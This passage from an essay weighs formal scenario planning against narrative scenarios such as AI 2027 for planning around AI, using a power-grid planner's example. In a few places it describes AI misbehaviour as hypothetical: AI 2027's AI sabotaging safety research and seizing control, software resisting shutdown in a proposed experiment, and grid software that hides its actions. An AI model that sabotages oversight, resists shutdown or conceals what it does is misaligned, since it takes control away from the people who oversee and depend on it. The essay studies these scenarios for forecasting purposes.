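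The third workshop had the most encouraging results for the method. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of investing in each type of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65.2% to 50.1%, and the share for a more flexible one rose from 12.3% to 23.1%. As with the students who widened their ranges, there was no control group, and the questionnaire identified which options were flexible, so some experts may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Although flexibility isn't always worth paying for, keeping options open is a sensible response to an uncertain future.

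The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, found that imagining many scenarios can lead people to assign them too much probability overall. As the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Mind Wide Open*, Tetlock had his experts imagine many ways Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. The experts then gave probabilities for futures of which exactly one had to happen, and the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The exercise affected open-minded experts, who drew on many different ideas, more than those who relied on one big theory.

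An example with invented figures shows the problem with such answers. Before her workshop, the grid planner assigns her four scenarios probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%. She then spends an afternoon on each scenario, working out how it could come about. Afterwards, she judges the probability of each one separately.

| Scenario | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Supplier | 50% | 45% | 33% |
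| Price War | 25% | 35% | 26% |
| Closed Doors | 15% | 30% | 22% |
| Open Season | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

If she meant her new figures, she would pay £45, £35, £30 and £25 for four bets that each pay £100 if that scenario happens. She would spend £135 and get back £100, whatever happened. Scaling the figures down to total 100% removes the contradiction, but Big Supplier has still fallen from 50% to 33%, and she has learned nothing about the world that would justify the drop.

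Tetlock's finding is compatible with Schoemaker's. If the planner had been far too sure of Big Supplier, 33% could well be closer to the truth than 50%. Imagining alternatives makes people less confident in the future they expected, and it continues to do so after they have reached a sensible estimate.

### Futures without probabilities

Planners can reply that Tetlock asked the wrong question, because scenarios are not meant to have probabilities attached. The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its scenarios are. It argues that calculation can't resolve uncertainty when people don't know the full range of possible outcomes.

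This reply is good enough for some decisions. If option C really did better than A and B in all four scenarios, the planner could choose it without knowing how likely any of them was. For other decisions, she needs only a rough probability. Suppose C costs £10 million more than A over ten years, and its only benefit is to save £500 million in Closed Doors by preventing a long blackout. With *p* for the probability of Closed Doors, C is worth the money if

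*p* × £500 million > £10 million,

which means *p* > 2%. She doesn't have to forecast anything precisely to decide that Closed Doors has more than a one-in-fifty chance.

If C cost £100 million instead, the threshold would be 20%, and she would have to decide whether the probability of Closed Doors was nearer 10% or 30%. The planners' reply doesn't help her decide that. She could avoid probabilities and pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but then her choice would depend on the most extreme scenario on the list, however unlikely it was, and so in effect on whoever drew up the list.

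Planners also use probabilities while they build the scenarios. They drop combinations that seem implausible, and some guides, including Schwartz's, advise choosing scenarios that are about equally likely, which requires estimating how likely each one is. The British office writes in its key findings that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". This implies that the office considers Open Frontier, where many countries and companies compete at the top, one of its less likely futures.

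People who use the scenarios also give them different weights. When Britain's health department adapted the set, it treated high AI capability as given and worked only with Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may have been a good choice, but it meant planning as if the two slower futures had a probability of zero.

It would be better to state rough probabilities and keep them separate from the scenarios. One group could write the scenarios, and another that hadn't spent time imagining them could estimate how likely each is, including the chance that none of them happens. The estimates might be poor, but people could argue about them, which they can't do with unwritten weightings.

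### The driver nobody named

The whole method depends on the list of drivers. If the planner had left "behaviour" off her table of five, she would have had four drivers and 81 combinations, and in all 81 the software would have done what its operators intended. She would have lost two-thirds of her original 243 futures without deciding to exclude any of them, and checking pairs would not have restored them.

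Some drivers are hard to name because they arise inside the organization. The slow loss of skill after the software cancels the drills is one of the most important things that could happen to her grid. Unlike a novelist, a scenario planner has no reason to avoid it for being dull. But by most definitions scenarios describe outside forces, and this one is inside her own control room. An engineer might raise it, or someone who remembered from Chiang's novella how the digients' owners had to manage after the company closed, but a workshop of people who work on AI policy probably wouldn't.

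Naming the driver may not be enough either. Schoemaker's article for MIT Sloan Management Review opens with Billy Mitchell, the American general who said that aeroplanes could sink battleships by bombing them. The secretary of war offered to stand on the bridge of a battleship while Mitchell tried it, and the secretary of the navy said Mitchell "should be writing dime novels". In 1921 Mitchell's bombers sank a captured German battleship in a test. Schoemaker tells the story to show why managers need scenario planning, but Mitchell had already supplied the scenario, and the two secretaries would have rejected it as implausible in a planning workshop.

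## Scenarios written as stories, compared with formal planning

A planner can fill in all four cells of a grid without explaining how the world gets to any of them. A narrative scenario focuses on that route. The writer starts from the present and follows one sequence of events, with dates and often characters, to an ending. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

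"AI 2027" follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems become good enough at programming to speed up the company's research. In early 2027 China steals one of these systems, and the race between the two countries tightens. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. Some of its staff suspect that the AI has goals of its own and is sabotaging safety research. Someone leaks the warning signs to the press, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. If they race on, AI eventually takes control of everything and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If they slow down, they barely manage to build AI that does what its makers intend.

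### Writing each period from the last

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then worked out what would follow, and continued this way until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. After 2026, AI's effect on AI research dominates the plot, and they thought progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described.

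Choosing the likeliest event at every step would not have worked. Eli Lifland, one of the team, explains why in Daniel Filan's *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something astonishing. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month. But over three years the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%,

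so a story made only of likely months would be quieter than the future will probably be. Lifland thinks the team should have included more surprises, although each one gives critics something improbable to point at. They also had to commit themselves on matters where any specific answer was unlikely. He remembers giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals they chose for the AI.

The team published several forecasts with the story, covering computing power, the AI's goals and the dates of various milestones. Lifland says the computing power figures went more or less straight into the plot. The forecasts of dates came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning instead of setting the story's dates, because moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's own estimate had already moved somewhat later by publication. The grid planner can change one entry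 in her table in a minute, but in a story where each event causes the next, changing a date can mean rewriting everything after it, which gives writers a reason to keep an outdated one.

The team reached the disastrous ending first, without aiming for it. They then wrote a hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were. They also tried to write a slowdown long enough to make AI safe with time to spare, but couldn't make the international politics believable. Someone working from a grid could have put "very capable AI" next to "close cooperation" and never noticed the difficulty. Their failure may have had as much to do with the writers as with the world. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is presented as a recommendation,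 not a prediction, so the team could let governments act as it hoped they would.

The two endings don't meet the planners' standard for a set of scenarios, because in both, one company leads, AI overtakes people in 2027, and the United States and China make a deal about what their AIs will do. Lifland himself gives about a one-in-five chance that getting from automated programming to superintelligence will take ten years or more. He considers those slower futures harder to analyse and less pressing, but a grid planner may need them most, because her contracts last that long.

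### The year in the title

Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI forecasts, dismissed the scenario as fiction and its conclusions as science-fiction nonsense, according to *Vodeći stručnjak za umjetnu inteligenciju produljio rok mogućeg uništenja čovječanstva*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list. Other readers took the scenario more literally than the team wanted and treated 2027 as the date the team expected. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later.

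An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remaining 48% to later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, yet there is an 80% chance that it is wrong, and the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029.

The reply is correct, but the team had encouraged the mistake. The page opens with a prediction, describes the story as a best guess and names predictive accuracy as the goal. Lifland agrees that the title contributed. He was also disappointed by how few good rival scenarios people wrote, even though the team had planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes. Rival scenarios would have helped more than a note, because with ten equally vivid ones in circulation, set anywhere from 2027 to 2060, readers could hardly have mistaken one of them for *the* forecast.

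### Marking it against events

People can check a story with dates as the dates pass, which is an advantage over *The Terminator*. The AI Futures Project checked its own scenario this way in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and expressed the results as a pace. If something takes twelve months when the scenario allowed six, the pace is 50%.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
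| Best score on a standard programming test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged the scores within each category first. A simple average of all 15 scores gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

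The team used the 65% figure to adjust its dates. In the scenario, the change from automated programming to superintelligence happens between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the scores are less precise than their decimals imply. The scenario scored worst on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can measure directly. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team explained that the low score was mostly due to the team having since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the *start* of the period. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong remarked that test scores and revenue can be graded exactly, while nobody can grade a claim that an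 AI is safe until something goes wrong. The scenario's ending depends on such safety claims.

Forecasters who wrote no story did not do obviously better. In a survey that the team cites, they expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The scenario's optimism about the test therefore probably didn't come from its being a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much just because they overshot.

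In July 2026 AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the pace from 65% to "more like 75%". The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also reported some clear misses. They found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as it does in the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, and the results of the survey they had chosen to track public attention to AI had not changed.

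METR, a research group that tests AI systems, sent four people to Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November that the company's progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that, if METR is right, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that the scenario reaches only five months later. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%.

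The evidence is hard to judge from outside because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam draws a very different conclusion from other companies' data. He finds that AI succeeds at 80% of real tasks inside Google only when those tasks would take a person around nine minutes. For OpenAI, his adjusted estimate is around 16 minutes. He estimates that *AI 2027* overstates the length of real research tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. METR and Naam could both be right, since AI might speed up a laboratory by finishing an enormous number of short tasks. In that case, *AI 2027* would be right about the speed, but partly for the wrong reasons.

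This record can't show whether the story's predictions are well calibrated, because that would take many predictions with stated probabilities, and most of the story has none. A year of good or bad marks also settles little, because dividing dates by 0.65 assumes a steady pace, and the plot depends on the pace changing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks anyone who rules out superintelligence in 2027 is clearly mistaken, but he also worries that some people now treat it as the baseline rather than as one possibility.

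### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Kokotajlo had tried this before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he published "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023, and so on. The *AI 2027* team credits him with foreseeing chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the use of more computing power on each answer. He also predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

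Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, assesses Kokotajlo's earlier scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, but lists some errors. Export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

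Alexander's assessment is not an independent test, because he is a friendly colleague and had an obvious reason to praise the first story in the series. Still, luck is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the science fiction writers. Several of Kokotajlo's correct predictions come from one connected account with dates, and few people had written anything like it, which makes it less likely that one of them would be right by chance. A tougher test would compare the story with what other well-informed people expected in 2021. If they already took half of it for granted, the story deserves less credit for that half.

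### Vignettes, novelists, a contest and a game

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 scenario for a workshop run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In the group's vignettes project, people post drafts of short stories about AI, and readers criticise whatever seems unrealistic. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* lists these stories alongside mainstream fiction, sorted by themes such as brain emulation or fast progress. It also rates each story's usefulness, though the group warns that the ratings are very rough. Readers' comments can get implausible elements such as time travel removed from a draft, but not from a finished film like *The Terminator*. However, readers who all know the same arguments may also remove ideas that are merely unfamiliar to them.

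Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned two professional writers, P. W. Singer and August Cole, to turn ideas from defence research into short stories, published in 2023 as *Stories from Tomorrow*. Such stories can help an officer picture what relying on a new device would be like. However, a ministry that commissions fiction about its own research will tend to get futures in which that research matters.

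The Future of Life Institute's 2022 world-building contest required entrants to describe a world in 2045 that they would want to live in and that had already had human-level AI for at least five years. They supplied a year-by-year timeline, two stories about a day in someone's life, and answers to set questions. The students in Budapest, who struggled to picture a good future, might have found the winning entries useful. The rules excluded disasters, so the hopeful entries don't show how likely a good future is.

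In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that Shahar Avin helped develop, players act as governments and AI companies, and facilitators work out what happens when their decisions conflict. The plot isn't written in advance, so the same opening leads to different endings, and players see alternatives that a single story leaves out. By 2024 the game's organisers had 43 games to draw on, and they reported that races between players were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements which then came under strain, and that computer security repeatedly mattered. Some of these patterns presumably come from the rules, though, since a game that rewards getting ahead will produce races.

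### Simulating the technology

In all of these methods, writers or players guess how people would react to a new technology. In *Nature* in 2025, Rahwan and colleagues described "science fiction science", which measures those reactions. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to different versions of a simulated technology and record what they do. The grid planner could put 60 operators in a simulated control room, have the software resist a shutdown in half the sessions, and count how many operators keep trying to shut it down.

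Rahwan and colleagues think that experimenters have neglected this approach because of serious threats to its validity. The operators would know that no hospital was about to lose power. They would also have used the software for only an hour, while real operators might have trusted it for five years. Even a perfect simulation would measure how people behave today, and the people who eventually use the technology may have grown up with something similar. Rahwan and colleagues suggest limiting which technologies researchers study and making the simulations more immersive. More immersion would make the danger to the hospital more convincing, but it couldn't reproduce the effect of using the software for five years.

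The experiment can give the probability of a reaction if the technology turns out as simulated, but it can't show whether the technology will turn out that way. Somebody still has to decide which technology to simulate, so the method needs scenarios to test.

### Closed Doors as a story

In Closed Doors, one of the planner's futures, her software changes faster than she can test it, and the software's owner or the owner's government can cut her off. Suppose she has chosen option C, with short contracts and regular drills, and somebody writes the first steps as a story.

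> By March 2029 a new version of the control software was arriving every nine days, and Denise's team needed twenty days to test one. For a while they tested every third version and took the others on trust. Nothing went wrong, so in June she cut each test to a day. They kept up the drills. On the first Tuesday of each month, Colin's shift turned the software off for an hour and ran the northern half of the network by hand. In September they misjudged a load, and four thousand homes lost power for eleven minutes. The software hadn't cut off a single home in two years. In October a man from the insurers came and asked what the hour was for. Denise told him, and he said they could go on covering it at eight times the price. Her director asked whether Colin's people could practise on a simulator instead, and they could, because the supplier had one. In January Washington stopped the supplier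 from selling its newest systems abroad. The old version would run until the licence ended in ninety days. Denise rang Colin, who had retired at Christmas.

In the planner's table, fast updates and the cut-off appear together in one cell. The story puts them in order, which matters because people have relaxed the precautions after months of good service by the time the letter arrives. The story also gives its characters reasons for what they do. None of them is stupid or wicked, and the insurer, for example, has correctly noticed that people make more mistakes than the software does.

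The insurer is the most useful thing the story adds. The planner's driving forces included attackers, liability law and the pace of research, but no one who could make practice too expensive. The story also shows that the table entry for option C in Closed Doors, "falls back on the staff", assumed several years of uninterrupted drills. She can act on the story without believing it, by asking her own insurer how it would price an hour of manual running. Unlike Denise's conversation, the answer would be evidence about the world.

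What the story conceals is how easily each step could have gone another way.

| Turning point | In the story | Two other ways it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Updates outpace testing | Denise shortens the tests | She refuses most updates; a regulator sets a minimum test |
| A drill causes a blackout | The insurer raises its price | The insurer doesn't react; the government covers drills |
| The price goes up | The drills move to the supplier's simulator | The company pays; several grids build their own simulator |
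| Washington restricts exports | The licence ends in 90 days | Power grids get an exemption; the supplier ignores the order |

Three options at each of four turning points give 3⁴ = 81 possible stories, and the reader has seen one. If the turns in the story had probabilities of 50%, 30%, 40% and 20%, each given the turns before it, the whole sequence would have a probability of 1.2%. The story still reads smoothly, and each event seems to follow from the last. Colin's retirement is there only because it makes a good ending, as a real network has more than one person who remembers how to run it.

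The remedy is to branch the story, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did once. The planner can't write all 81 versions, but she could write a second one starting from the turn that matters most to her decision. That is probably the third turn, because the company loses its practice on the real network there.

### Three approaches on the four tests

| Test | Free fiction | Narrative scenarios | Formal planning |
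|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Very wide across the genre, narrow in famous works | Narrow, usually one or two lines | Even across the drivers on the list, blind to the rest |
| Detail | Often strong on daily life, weak on who owns and runs the AI | Strongest, with dates and causes | Thin, unless somebody adds a story |
| Calibration | Poor guide to probabilities; *evidence lacking* on how far AI films shift them | Dated claims can be marked, but mainly one team has been; *evidence lacking* on readers | Mixed results on confidence; can make people overrate many futures at once |
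| Action | Striking anecdotes, such as Reagan and *WarGames* | Wide attention; *evidence lacking* on decisions | More flexible choices in one workshop, without a control group |

Formal planning gets only a mixed mark for calibration because of the workshop experiments and Tetlock's finding about inflated probabilities. Narrative scenarios get credit for attention because *AI 2027* reached people who would not read a table of scores. Večernji list reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, alluded to it in an interview, though that does not show that it influenced policy.

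The table also shows why it would be a mistake to choose one method over the other. Novelists can come up with the insurer, but they have no reason to check that their books cover the range of possible futures. Formal planners do check, but only across the drivers they have already named.

### Using stories to find drivers

An obvious proposal is to use stories to find the drivers, and a formal method to spread the scenarios across a wide range and check them. The planner would first read or commission varied stories and note only the cause of what went wrong in each. From Closed Doors, she would take the driver "how insurers treat manual running", with three states: they penalise it, ignore it or require it.

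She would then add this to her earlier table of five drivers with three states each. After she excluded contradictions, 189 combinations remained, and adding the new driver makes 189 × 3 = 567. But she only has to check 45 new pairs, because she compares the new driver's three states with the 15 she already had.

Next she would choose a handful of very different combinations, for example by requiring any two to differ on at least four of the six drivers. Five versions of the same robot uprising would fail this test, and so would a set in which AI always does what its operators intend. Finally, somebody would write a short story for each combination, and she would check the stories for causes missing from the table. If new stories keep producing new drivers, the list isn't ready. A separate group would estimate the probabilities.

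Stories could also help at this stage by keeping the group from excluding pairs of states that only look implausible, such as software that has full control of the grid and hides what it is doing. Before excluding a pair for any reason except logic, the group could ask one member to spend an hour trying to write a page in which it happens. If the page is coherent, the pair stays in. The group should not treat the pair as more probable because of this, since a good writer can make almost anything coherent for a page.

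The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* comes close to the later steps. Its two main variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether there is one dominant developer or several, nearly match the planner's. It tells each of its five scenarios as a story with two paths, giving ten endings in all, so readers see an alternative in every future. The centre used morphological analysis and groups of experts loosely modelled on Delphi, a technique in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. It doesn't claim that others could simply repeat the procedure.

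One objection is that the list of drivers will have the same gaps as the stories. If authors avoid dull futures, a planner who takes her drivers from published fiction will never come across the insurer. She could get round this by picking some combinations of drivers at random, however unpromising they look, and commissioning writers to work out what would happen in each.

The work required is a harder problem to solve. *AI 2027* took three full-time people and several helpers more than a year from the first draft, and few electricity companies could spare that many people for that long. The planner needs stories to identify causes, not to engage an audience, so hers can be much shorter, and the page about Denise would be enough.

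The evidence for combining the methods is indirect. In the experiment on medical AI, people who discussed a story listed a wider range of harms than people who had none, but neither group built scenarios or made a decision. A better trial would randomly assign planning teams to start with stories, a formal workshop or both, and give each team equal time. Engineers who didn't know which team had produced which list could then count the important drivers on each list that the other teams had missed.
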